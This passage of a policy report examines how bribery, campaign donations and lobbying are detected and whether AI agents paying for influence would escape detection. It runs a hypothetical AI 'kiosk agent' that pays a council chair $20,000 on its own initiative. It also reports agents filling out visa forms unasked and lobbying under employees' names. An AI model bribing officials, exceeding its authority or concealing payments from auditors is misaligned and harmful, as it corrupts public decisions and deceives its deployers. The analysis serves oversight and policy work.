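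However, a few very valuable projects account for most of the average gain. The median expected value was −0.01 per cent, so the typical bribe roughly broke even. Cheung and colleagues found the same pattern. An agent that planned for the typical case would have much less reason to bribe, even if it had no scruples.

### What the fall of an auditor revealed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates hidden misconduct without deciding which companies were guilty. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, after its client Enron was found in 2001 to have falsified its accounts. About a fifth of large American listed companies had used Andersen and now needed new auditors. Those auditors had strong reason to examine the old books closely, and journalists and investors were looking for similar fraud at the same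 companies.

Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, and if the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, then

share of fraud normally caught = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

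For example, if fraud was found at 2 per cent of the other companies and 6 per cent of former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny would catch a third of it.

The study's best estimate of the share caught is also about a third (33 per cent, with a confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent). It is based on the two measures that auditors influence most. The individual estimates were 29 per cent for frauds that auditors exposed, 34 per cent for accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors, 47 per cent for shareholder lawsuits and 52 per cent for enforcement by the financial regulator.

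Before the collapse, Andersen's clients did no worse than the other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or likely fraud, once Dyck and colleagues allowed for differences such as size and industry. This suggests that Andersen's clients were not more prone to fraud to begin with. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the experiment for 2004–2006, after the panic had passed, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Together, these results are much stronger support than Karpoff and colleagues could offer for their lookalikes. However, the estimate for frauds exposed by auditors rests on only 21 cases.

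It is less plausible that the new auditors found all the fraud. Any they missed would make the true detection rate lower than a third, so Dyck and colleagues treat their figure as an upper limit. The Enron scandal probably also made auditors stricter with other companies, which would also make the estimate too high.

A detection rate of a third would be far too optimistic for bribery. Most of these frauds misled investors through the accounts, and auditors, short sellers and shareholders' lawyers all have reasons to look for that. A bribe can be recorded as a consultant's fee in accounts that look truthful. The median bribe in Karpoff and colleagues' sample was 0.03 per cent of the company's market value, too small for most investors to notice or care about. They also found that news of bribery alone did no lasting damage to the company's reputation with its customers, suppliers or investors.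 The studies also count different things, since Dyck and colleagues include misconduct that came out without any official sanction. For long-running bribery by big companies, a detection rate somewhat above 6 per cent but well below a third seems reasonable.

The Andersen episode also suggests how AI bribery might be exposed. If a widely used AI agent were found to have paid an official, every company that had deployed it would come under suspicion, much as Andersen's clients did, and auditors could search all their payments for the same pattern. That could mean thousands of companies, whereas a human fixer who is caught casts doubt on only a handful of clients. The first case would be as hard to find as ever, but finding it might make later cases much easier to detect.

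### When governments lose interest

All these rates depend on how much a government wants to catch bribers. American enforcement against foreign bribery rose about twentyfold between the early 2000s and 2010 because the Justice Department made it a priority, and nothing suggests that American companies became that much more corrupt.

Politics may also affect which companies face American foreign bribery cases. Cohen and Li (2024), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, found that cases against foreign firms become over 21 per cent more likely before Senate elections, with no such rise for American multinationals in the same senators' states. They also found that cases brought before elections tend to be weaker. In *Do Individual US Senators Manipulate the Timing of FCPA Enforcement Actions?*, the Harvard law professor Matthew Stephenson (2022) had already flatly rejected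 the idea when it appeared in a working paper. Individual senators' influence is therefore disputed, but a president's influence became obvious in 2025.

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening foreign bribery investigations for 180 days, apart from exceptions approved by the attorney general, and to review existing ones. In June the department issued new guidelines that gave priority to bribery that was linked to drug cartels and other international criminal groups, deprived American companies of business, or threatened national security. The department also told prosecutors to concentrate on serious misconduct by individuals rather than routine business practices.

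Enforcement was weakening before this. The law firm Jones Day counted 25 Justice Department indictments and guilty pleas of individuals for foreign bribery in 2019 but only nine in 2023. Enforcement did not stop completely afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for December 2025* mentions the department's "winning streak" in foreign bribery trials.

Even in late 2026, it is too early to measure the pause's effect by counting sanctions. If cases still take about seven years, most companies and people sanctioned in 2026 paid their bribes long before 2025. Prosecutors also normally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a later administration could still pursue a company that paid bribes during the pause.

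Self-reports could fall sooner. A company confesses mainly because it fears that someone else will expose it and that the penalty will then be worse. If prosecutors seem uninterested, its lawyers may advise it to fix the problem and say nothing. In May 2025 the department tried to encourage self-reports by making it more certain that companies that confess, cooperate and fix the problem will escape prosecution. But a promise of leniency gives a company little reason to confess if it doesn't expect to be prosecuted anyway. A government that stops looking for bribes may therefore also lose much of the information it gets from companies.

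The kiosk agent's bribe would be a domestic case under other laws, which the pause didn't affect. But local prosecutors also have priorities, which may not include a bribe for a council permit.

### When the payer is software

Whistleblowers started about 32 of the roughly 300 OECD cases with a known source, or one in ten. If a payer had no human accomplices in the company, and the only effect was that nobody blew the whistle, the loss would therefore be modest. If companies also stopped reporting themselves, a little under half of the cases with a known source would lose that source. These figures are rough, because some of those cases might still have come out another way. Police investigations, foreign requests and press reports would remain, and none of them requires a human payer.

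There is no reason to expect self-reports to disappear altogether. An internal auditor who asks what a consultant did for $20,000 can ask the same question about an agent's payment, and may get a better answer if the agent's instructions and messages are on file. A company buying the kiosk business would have as much reason as any other buyer to check its past payments. These controls fail if the company lets the agent that makes the payments also keep the books and answer the auditor's questions. Companies normally divide these jobs between people so that one dishonest employee can't both steal and hide the theft, and they would need to do the same with software.

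Whether a company reports a bribe it discovers internally depends on what the owner knew. An owner who ordered the bribe has as much to hide as the managers in the OECD's cases. If an AI agent paid the bribe on its own initiative, without the owner's knowledge, the company may be less likely to discover it but more likely to report it, because the company can use the agent's logs to show that no human intended the crime.

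The recipient and any intermediary outside the company could still reveal the bribe, as they could if a human had paid it. Inside the company, the simplest way to create a possible witness is to require a person to approve every payment to a new recipient. The approver might not recognize the bribe, but would have seen the consultant's name and could remember it when the council votes. The kiosk agent can spend up to $60,000 without approval, so its $20,000 payment would go out before any colleague could question it.

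## Campaign money and lobbying: what disclosure rules reveal

The kiosk agent could avoid bribery by giving its $20,000 to the chair's campaign or spending it on a lobbyist. The law would normally require someone to report either payment, so outsiders could see it without an audit or an informer.

American federal law provides for three main kinds of record.

| Record | Who files it | What a reader can learn | What stays hidden |
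|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign finance report | Candidates, parties and political committees | Donors' names, amounts and dates | Whether a donor was passing on someone else's money |
| Lobbying report | Lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists | Client, lobbyists, topics and total spending | Which officials the lobbyists contacted and what they said |
| Foreign-agent filing | People and firms that do political work for a foreign principal | The principal, the work and the payments | Anyone who fails to register |

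### Reports of donations

Federal candidates report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes what they file. They must list everyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, with the donor's address, occupation and employer. In the 2026 elections an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Corporations can't give to federal candidates, most foreigners can't give at all, and nobody may give in another person's name. Council elections come under state and local rules, which vary.

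Contribution limits also make a large gift harder to hide. If the chair's city allowed $1,000 per donor, the kiosk agent would need twenty straw donors to disguise $20,000, and automation couldn't reduce the number of people who knew. If each donor had an independent 2 per cent chance of telling someone, the chance that at least one would talk is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

Larger sums usually go to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with a candidate. A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor can be a "dark money" group, an organisation that spends on elections without revealing where its money comes from. AI companies, executives and investors gave to both kinds of group before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

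Even a complete and honest disclosure report does not show who chose the candidate. Hodges (2025), in *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*, describes asking OpenAI's agent to give $50 to a Senate candidate. The agent found the donation page, selected the amount and reached the payment form, where Hodges took over and entered the card details. Hodges suspected that the agent could have completed the donation alone if it had a saved login. Any report of the donation would name Hodges, and it would look the same if the agent had also chosen the candidate.

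The FEC has allowed committees to accept bitcoin since 2014, but they must collect the same details about the donor as they would for a cheque. This limits how much cryptocurrency changes disclosure, although International IDEA's *Political Finance in the Digital Age* (2024) lists it among the technologies reshaping American campaign finance. The public ledger adds a second record of the payment, but it doesn't show whether the person named on the form controls the address that paid.

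British parties must check that anyone who gives more than £500 is a "permissible donor", such as a registered voter or a company that does business in the UK. Since 2024 they have also had to report donations of more than £11,180. By the end of 2025 ministers were considering a ban on cryptocurrency donations, which the Electoral Commission had until then treated like other gifts. A British kiosk company would pass the donor check without lying, just as it would pass a bank's checks.

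EU countries have their own donation laws, but an EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Advertisers must name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls that sponsor. If they use personal data to target people, they must also state whether an AI system helped with the targeting. Few disclosure rules mention AI, and this one concerns who sees the advertisement, not who decided to pay for it.

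### Registers of lobbyists and foreign agents

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays for work that includes contacting federal officials more than once. It excludes anyone who spends less than a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A lobbying firm must register if it expects to earn more than $3,500 a quarter from lobbying for a client, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The Act doesn't cover lobbying of city councils, so the kiosk company's lobbyist would appear only in a state or local register, if there is one.

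The Foreign Agents Registration Act is broader. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, it can apply to anyone in the United States who acts at the request or direction of a foreign government, company or individual and tries to influence officials or the public. It can also apply to someone who hands out money on the foreign party's behalf, and no contract is required. Agents of foreign companies can often register as ordinary lobbyists instead and disclose less.

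The UK's lobbying register is much narrower, because it covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client. A company that lobbies through its own staff doesn't appear. Since July 2025 a separate scheme has required people to register political work done at the direction of a foreign state. The EU's Transparency Register includes companies' own lobbyists, but it is based on an agreement between the EU institutions. Its main sanction is that senior officials are supposed to refuse to meet unregistered lobbyists.

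### Whether anyone checks

The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It lost that quorum in spring 2025 and had only two commissioners throughout the 2026 midterm campaign. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two new commissioners, who would restore the quorum. But the commission has lost many experienced staff, and its votes often end in a partisan tie.

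The FEC still published reports during this time and flagged problems such as missing data and donations over the limit. In terms of the five steps from payment to sanction, it could record a trace and raise a flag but go no further. (The Justice Department could still prosecute deliberate violations.)

The commission also couldn't issue advisory opinions, which campaigns request when they don't know how the law applies to something new. A campaign that wanted to know whether it could accept donations chosen by an AI agent would have had to guess. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) found no federal statute or regulation that specifically addressed AI in campaigns. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), the FEC lacked the quorum to act when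 two members of Congress asked it for help with AI chatbots in July 2026.

GAO audits lobbying reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) drew a random sample and found documents to support the stated income or spending in an estimated 94 per cent of quarterly reports. Lobbyists must also report their political donations, and about 7 per cent of those reports left something out. These are good results, but GAO isn't required to look for lobbyists who never registered, or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place. Like Olken's village auditors, GAO can tell whether the paperwork is in order, but that doesn't identify people who avoid filing it.

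Enforcement consists mostly of getting lobbyists to file overdue reports. The federal prosecutor's office in Washington received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 per cent of these cases by December 2025. The office assigns one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals to this work, and brings in prosecutors as needed. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes foreign-agent enforcement as relatively limited over the past year, although the Justice Department issued a public warning in September.

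### What a lawful donation can buy

None of this would matter much if donations didn't buy influence, but it is hard to tell whether they do. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them, so donors could get more meetings even if no politician cared about the money.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, a liberal campaign group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had given to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar politicians and randomly picked one office in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as donors. The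 other offices received an email describing them as constituents. The emails were otherwise identical, and neither claimed that the visitors had given to that particular politician.

| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
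| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not significantly more likely to get a meeting, but the people they met were more senior. A member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to meet the visitors in eight of the 64 "donor" offices and three of the other 127. These numbers are small, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The result is less certain for members of Congress alone (p = 0.07).

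Kalla and Broockman varied what the offices knew, not whether anyone had donated. An office may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The experiment also shows little about whether access changes policy. Only nine of the politicians later co-sponsored the bill, in equal proportions in both groups, and some of their offices had never answered the email.

By contrast, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, found no evidence that officials treated donors better at the local level, where the kiosk agent operates. The study was based on public-records requests sent to municipalities in five states. But officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas politicians can choose whom to meet, so the officials in the study had less opportunity to favour donors.

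Asking politicians for access takes little effort, and an AI agent could send thousands of requests on behalf of people who really had donated. Nobody would have broken the law, and the donations would be on file. An outsider could notice the influence only by comparing the donations with the politicians' calendars, which American politicians mostly don't have to publish.

### How four schemes came to light

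Court and official records from four well-known cases show how little disclosure contributes when people are determined to hide a payment.

| Case | Money involved | How long it ran | What seems to have started the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX donations | More than $100 million | At least a year, to 2022 | The company's collapse |
| Ohio House Bill 6 | About $60 million | Three years, 2017–2020 | Informants and undercover agents |
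| Senator Menendez | Hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash, gold and gifts | About four years, 2018–2022 | Apparently an FBI inquiry into other people |
| European Parliament and Qatar | About €1.5 million in seized cash | About four years, to 2022 (alleged) | Intelligence services |

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw money it no longer had. Prosecutors alleged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used customers' deposits for political donations. A 2023 indictment described more than 300 donations made through straw donors or with company money. Two executives who had donated under their own names, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it, but a jury convicted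 him of fraud.

Anyone could have looked up Salame's and Singh's donations on the FEC's website while the scheme was running. The entries were plausible because rich executives give millions to politicians. The transfers that funded the donations were in the company's accounts, which outsiders had no reason to examine until the company failed.

In Ohio, the disclosure rules didn't produce even a false record. The electricity company FirstEnergy paid about $60 million, mostly through a dark money group secretly controlled by Larry Householder, who became speaker of the state's House of Representatives. In return, he pushed through House Bill 6, a 2019 law that gave two nuclear plants a bailout worth more than $1 billion. FirstEnergy admitted its role and paid a $230 million penalty, and a jury convicted Householder in 2023. The FBI's affidavit relies heavily on what people told agents. Undercover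 agents recorded a lobbyist involved in the scheme, and a political operative went to the FBI after another lobbyist offered him money for inside information about a campaign to repeal the law. Bank records then showed where the money had gone.

Robert Menendez, a senator from New Jersey, took cash, gold bars and a car from businessmen in return for favours, some of which helped the government of Egypt. A jury convicted him in 2024. The public record is less clear about how the case began. At the trial, an FBI employee described watching Menendez at a restaurant dinner in 2019, although he was apparently not the target. Investigators later used phone messages and bank records, and found more than $480,000 in cash when they searched his home in 2022.

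The investigation into the Qatar affair began with Belgium's state security service, which worked with foreign counterparts and passed its findings to prosecutors. In December 2022 police arrested Eva Kaili, a vice-president of the European Parliament, and several others on suspicion of taking money from Qatar and Morocco. Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former member of the Parliament, agreed to confess and cooperate. Kaili denies wrongdoing, as do both governments. The campaign group that Panzeri ran was not in the Transparency Register.

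As far as the public record shows, none of these four cases started with a campaign report, a lobbying register or a bank's suspicious transaction report. Financial records mattered a great deal, but only after investigators had learned from other sources where to look. Four famous cases can't show how often each method works, and undiscovered schemes may have looked quite different.

Cash found in a senator's house or a Brussels flat would be just as incriminating if the buyer were an AI. If the company that deployed the agent went bankrupt, whoever took over its books might find the agent's instructions along with the payments. Evidence like that in the Ohio case would be harder to get, because the FBI got much of it from lobbyists who said too much to people they trusted. A human lobbyist working for an AI buyer could still do the same.

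### Influence that isn't a crime

Investigators can't catch a payment as a bribe if the law doesn't treat it as one. The US Supreme Court has narrowed federal bribery law several times. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), it ruled that an official who accepts a campaign donation commits extortion only if the donation is in return for an explicit promise to perform or not perform an official act. A donation made merely in the hope of favorable treatment doesn't meet that standard.

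*McDonnell v. United States* (2016) concerned what the official does in return. Virginia governor Robert McDonnell and his wife accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement, and McDonnell arranged meetings and hosted an event for him. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction because a meeting, a phone call or an event is not by itself an "official act". To meet that definition, the official must make a decision or take an action on a specific government matter, agree to do so, or press another official to do so.

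In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a federal law often used against state and local officials covers bribes but not gratuities, which are rewards that nobody agreed on beforehand. James Snyder, the mayor of Portage, Indiana, had received $13,000 from a truck company after the city bought about $1.1 million worth of trucks from it. States and cities can still ban gratuities, and many do.

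Suppose the committee's chair votes for the single permit and, a month later, the kiosk company pays $20,000. The payment is a bribe under the federal law in *Snyder* if they agreed on it before the vote; otherwise, that law doesn't apply. Investigators now need evidence of the agreement as well as the money. This distinction could matter often, because more than half of the payments that Cheung and colleagues could date came after the contract. An AI buyer might be easier to convict than a human fixer, who can make a deal without writing anything down, because an agent that negotiated by email would have put the terms in writing.

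These rulings also make detection rates harder to interpret, because a narrower definition of bribery removes schemes from both the detected and the undetected totals. The detection rate could therefore rise while people bought as much influence as before. If the kiosk agent paid only for introductions to officials, it might commit no federal crime.

### Who files when an AI agent decides

American disclosure laws place duties on a "person". The FEC's regulation (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 11. Federal Elections § 11.100.10 Person*, 2025) defines a person as an individual, a corporation, a union or another organisation or group. The foreign-agent law has a similar list (OpenJurist, *22 USC 611*), and neither list mentions software.

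In most cases this causes no difficulty, because the money belongs to someone on the list. If the kiosk agent hires a lobbying firm, the firm reports the kiosk company as its client and names its own human lobbyists. If the agent pays for political advertisements, the company is the sponsor. *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) describes letting AI models run advertising agencies on $100 a week to promote a newsletter about AI and politics. The models made the creative and budget decisions, but a label naming the payer would still have led to the newsletter.

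Detection gets harder when the agent does the lobbying itself, for example by emailing congressional staff about a federal food rule. The Lobbying Disclosure Act counts electronic messages as lobbying contacts, but a lobbyist must be an individual, and an organisation lobbying for itself registers only if at least one of its employees is a lobbyist. If no human at the company spends a fifth of their time on lobbying, the company arguably has nothing to register, however many emails the agent sends. A court might reject such a literal reading, since Congress passed the Act to show the public who is paying to influence officials. Until one does, a company could sincerely believe that it had no duty to file. The recipients might not notice that an AI is lobbying them either, since the Stockholm café's agent wrote to officials under employees' names.

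Lobbying forms come closest to recording who is in control on the line for "affiliated organisations". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines these as outside entities that pay more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and actively take part in planning, supervising or controlling it. An AI agent would not be listed even if it did all the planning, because it is not an entity that contributes money. A bill that the Senate passed in late 2025 would make lobbyists name any foreign government or party that helps direct their work, even if it pays nothing, according to Inside Political Law's *Senate Advances Bills to Broaden Foreign Agent Disclosures in Lobbying Reports* (2026). Congress could write a similar rule requiring lobbyists to disclose any software that helps direct their work.

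### Whether the owner is responsible

Many lawyers would say that none of this needs new law, because whoever owns the money is responsible for how it is spent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the legal literature, explains that this view usually rests on the principle that an agent's acts bind the principal when the agent is carrying out the principal's instructions. Campaign finance law fits this view fairly well, because the FEC can seek civil penalties without proving that anyone broke the rules deliberately. A kiosk company whose agent made an illegal donation could be fined even if its owner did not know about the donation.

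The opposing view is that these rules fail when the agent acts without instructions. Bribery requires corrupt intent, and campaign finance violations are crimes only when they are knowing and wilful. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system can carry out a criminal act but lacks the guilty mind the law requires. The owner of the kiosk company may lack one too, having asked only for higher profits. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) likewise describes the challenge of holding a company's human founder liable for what autonomous agents do.

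British law comes closer to covering bribes that an AI agent pays without its owner's knowledge. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The owner's ignorance is no defence. But prosecutors must show that the associated person would be guilty of bribery, and software is neither a person nor capable of guilt, so even this offence may not cover an AI agent acting alone.

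Both views seem right about different things. Disclosure rules and civil penalties reach the company, and for most AI buyers that is the most useful name to have, because the company gains from the influence. Criminal law has a gap when nobody intended the bribe, but it affects the payer much more than the recipient. A chair who knowingly sells a vote is guilty whether the buyer is a person, a company or a program, and investigators who can charge the chair still have a reason to pursue the case.

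Neither view helps much if nobody can find the owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent can create further agents without registering them or recording who authorized them. A donation arranged by the third agent in such a chain might still carry a human name, but the name could belong to a straw donor who might not know who began the chain. Official forms don't prevent this. Anthropic's agents filled out visa applications on the State Department's website without being told to, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026).

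*The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests making companies that deploy agents strictly liable when the agents break the law, which would remove the need to prove intent. This would give the kiosk company a strong reason to read its agent's logs and require approval for political spending, though it wouldn't reveal any payments directly. Legislators could also add a line to donation and lobbying forms stating whether software chose the recipient or the amount. Outsiders could then measure how much lawful influence AI agents buy, which no American register now records. The line wouldn't help catch straw donors, because it relies on filers to tell the truth.

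## Statistical screening: forensic accounting, red flags and machine learning

Donation registers, tender notices and company accounts contain far more entries than anyone has time to read. Statistical screening uses a computer to pick out odd entries for auditors and investigators to check first. It helps mainly with raising a flag, the second of the five steps from payment to sanction. Someone still has to find out whether an odd entry is a bribe, a mistake or a coincidence.

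Some of these methods look for the habits of people who hide payments, which an AI buyer may not share. Others examine an official's decisions or assets, which depend much less on who paid.

### Invented numbers

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the first pages of books of logarithms, which listed numbers starting with 1, were more worn than the rest. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed the pattern in more than 20 sets of data in 1938, as Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, recount. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers whose first digit is d is

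P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1 per cent for 1, 17.6 per cent for 2 and 4.6 per cent for 9. Steady growth is one reason for this pattern. A company whose sales grow by 10 per cent a year takes about seven years to get from $100,000 to $200,000, but only about 13 months to get from $900,000 to $1 million. Its sales figures therefore start with 1 for much longer than with 9.

People who make up figures tend to use the digits more evenly, according to *Significant Digits* (2023), which applies the law to fraud on blockchains. To measure the difference, an auditor can calculate

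Q = sum over the nine digits of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose a company has 200 invoices from consultants. If the amounts follow Benford's law, about 60 should start with 1 and about nine with 9, and Q will exceed 15.5 only about one time in 20. If somebody invented all 200 amounts and used every first digit equally often, Q would be about 80.

Not all honest data follow Benford's law (telephone numbers don't, for example). Testing for it is also little use against a single bribe. The kiosk agent's $20,000 would be one number among thousands, and it would be accurate, because the money did leave the account. The test could help only if someone had forged a series of invoices to explain such payments.

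Forgers can also learn about Benford's law. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, studied this problem with the European Commission's research centre, which looks for fraud in customs declarations. Their tests use later digits as well as the first, to catch a trader who gets the first digits right and makes up the rest. One test compares totals. If you move the decimal point in Benford data so that every number lies between 1 and 10, the numbers starting with 1 should add up to about the same total as those starting with 9. In one EU country, some traders already under suspicion passed the usual first-digit test but looked highly suspicious on the new ones. Barabesi and colleagues say only that such traders deserve closer checks.

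It is less clear what numbers invented by an AI system would look like. Shao and colleagues found that a large body of language-model training text closely follows Benford's law. They then gave six openly available models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all digits equally often, and the models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's incorrect answers, the first wrong digits closely followed Benford's law. These were fairly small models doing sums, so the result doesn't show that an AI agent's forged invoices would pass an audit. But the first-digit test relies on people's tendency to depart from Benford's law when they invent numbers, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same of software trained on real figures. The tests that Barabesi and colleagues propose should be more reliable, because they compare more of each number with genuine trade data.

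### Red flags in public contracts

When a city invites bids for a contract and only one company responds, the tender may have been designed for that company. Fazekas, Toth and King (2013) used this idea to build a corruption risk index from Hungarian procurement records. They looked for tender features that tend to accompany restricted competition, such as the failure to publish a call for bids. *An Objective Corruption Risk Index Using Public Procurement Data*, a later account of the index, also links these features to the same company winning repeatedly. The index scores each contract, and averaging the scores shows which public bodies or regions carry the most risk. To check the index, Fazekas and colleagues compared it with companies' profits and political connections.

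Fazekas and Kocsis (2020), in *Uncovering High-Level Corruption*, applied a similar score, along with single bidding, to 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries. A high score is a reason to investigate but does not prove corruption, since some markets have few suppliers. Integrity Watch's *Red Flags*, a public website that flags EU tenders, includes a similar warning.

Officials can learn to avoid the flags. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2022), in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, studied almost 13,000 Italian roadwork contracts, about 15 per cent of which had gone to companies whose owners or top managers the police had investigated for corruption-related crimes. Some of the best-known warning signs did not predict these companies, or predicted the opposite. For instance, officials who skipped the normal procedure because of "urgency" were less likely to hire one of them.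 Decarolis and Giorgiantonio's explanation is that corrupt officials avoid claiming urgency because they know the anti-corruption authority watches for it. Another possibility is that most of the urgent jobs really were urgent.

A second result makes their explanation more convincing. For about 3,500 contracts, they collected 20 further indicators, including many that the authority didn't systematically track, such as compulsory visits to the worksite. In one scandal near Naples, an official had used such visits to find out which companies were interested and passed their names to the local mafia, which could then scare the companies off. Adding the new indicators improved the predictions of their most flexible machine-learning model, but not those of two simpler ones. They conclude that governments should limit access to information about which features they monitor. But this would also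 prevent journalists and losing bidders from using the flags.

Red flags describe the tender, which an official designs, so an AI buyer doesn't directly make them less effective. But it might help the official avoid them, since it can read every published study of red flags, while a human fixer probably knows only a few rules of thumb.

The kiosk agent wants a new permit rule rather than a contract, so there are no bids to count. The city could still count the companies that would benefit from the rule. If only one company in the city has enough kiosks to make a single permit worthwhile, the rule resembles a tender with one bidder, no matter who proposed it.

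### Officials' wealth and income

Many countries require senior officials to declare what they own and earn. If an official's declarations are complete, an investigator can look for secret income with simple arithmetic:

unexplained money = increase in assets minus debts + spending − lawful income after tax

Suppose the committee's chair takes home $90,000 in a year and spends $75,000, yet the chair's savings grow by $35,000. The unexplained amount is 35,000 + 75,000 − 90,000, or $20,000. But investigators usually have to estimate spending, and an estimate 20 per cent too high would wrongly add $15,000 to the unexplained amount.

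Armenia has automated part of this check, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review by the Norwegian anti-corruption research centre U4. The Armenian system compares each new declaration with the official's earlier ones and with other government databases, and any discrepancy leads to a full analysis of the official's assets. The system started with a fixed list of risk indicators, and its designers plan to let it learn new ones from the data. China's Zero Trust programme linked large government databases to search for officials' conflicts of interest and odd movements of money. U4 notes that the programme's secrecy and use of private data caused serious concern.

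Volunteers in Brazil have shown that outsiders can run a check of this kind too. Their program, Rosie, searches expense claims by members of Congress for oddities, such as a politician who seems to have been in two places at once. It has flagged 8,276 claims involving 735 politicians, and spending on meals fell by about 10 per cent after its launch. The fall suggests that politicians respond when someone checks their claims against other records, although inflating meal expenses is different from bribery.

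These checks work the same way whoever paid the official. An AI buyer can get round them only by giving the official something that a declaration doesn't cover, such as a job for a cousin or money for a campaign. The more serious limitation is that a discrepancy points to the recipient, not the payer. Many local officials may also not have to declare their assets at all.

### Models trained on past cases

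Machine learning can combine hundreds of weak signs that no auditor would think to put together. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) used the results of Brazil's audit lottery to train a model that estimates how likely auditors are to find serious irregularities, such as fraud or illegal purchasing. Their data included 797 items from municipal budgets, such as spending on transport and income from property taxes. The model consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the budget, and every new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

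A 2021 draft by Ash and colleagues reports that the model was right 72 per cent of the time on data it had not seen. Always guessing "not corrupt" would have been right 58 per cent of the time. But the same town could appear in the training data for one year and in the test data for another, so the model may partly have learned to recognise towns. When Ash and colleagues tested it only on towns absent from the training data, accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, between four and five percentage points better than always guessing "not corrupt".

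In a simulation, audits guided by the model found 84 per cent more corrupt towns than the same number of random audits. A corrupt town's chance of being audited in a given year rose from 3.6 to 6.7 per cent, which is still low. The simulation may overstate these gains for towns that auditors have never visited, because the model has less information about them.

In *Gotham city*, de Blasio, D'Ignazio and Letta (2022) used police records to predict which Italian municipalities would have at least one case of corruption, fraud or a similar crime. They chose a single decision tree so that officials could understand it. The tree uses only a town's population, its recent crime record and how many residents commute elsewhere. In the test data for 2012, it identified 173 of the 233 affected towns, or 74 per cent. But it flagged 493 towns in total, so only 35 per cent of its flags were right.

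The decision tree classified 85 per cent of towns correctly, but labelling every town clean would have been correct for 91 per cent. De Blasio and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox, in which a model that never detects a rare crime can be the most accurate. *Mafia, Politics and Machine Predictions*, by Campedelli, Daniele and Le Moglie, reports a model that identified up to 96 per cent of the Italian councils that the mafia had infiltrated, but this figure doesn't show how many clean councils the model would flag.

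Such models find places where corruption is likely rather than individual deals. *What Predicts Corruption?* (Colonnelli, Gallego and Prem, 2020) found that business activity, financial development and education predicted corruption in Brazilian towns better than political features did. The kiosk agent's bribe would not change any of these or appear in the city's budget. If AI buyers made it cheap to approach officials in towns where human fixers had never bothered to go, a model trained on old cases would send auditors to the wrong places.

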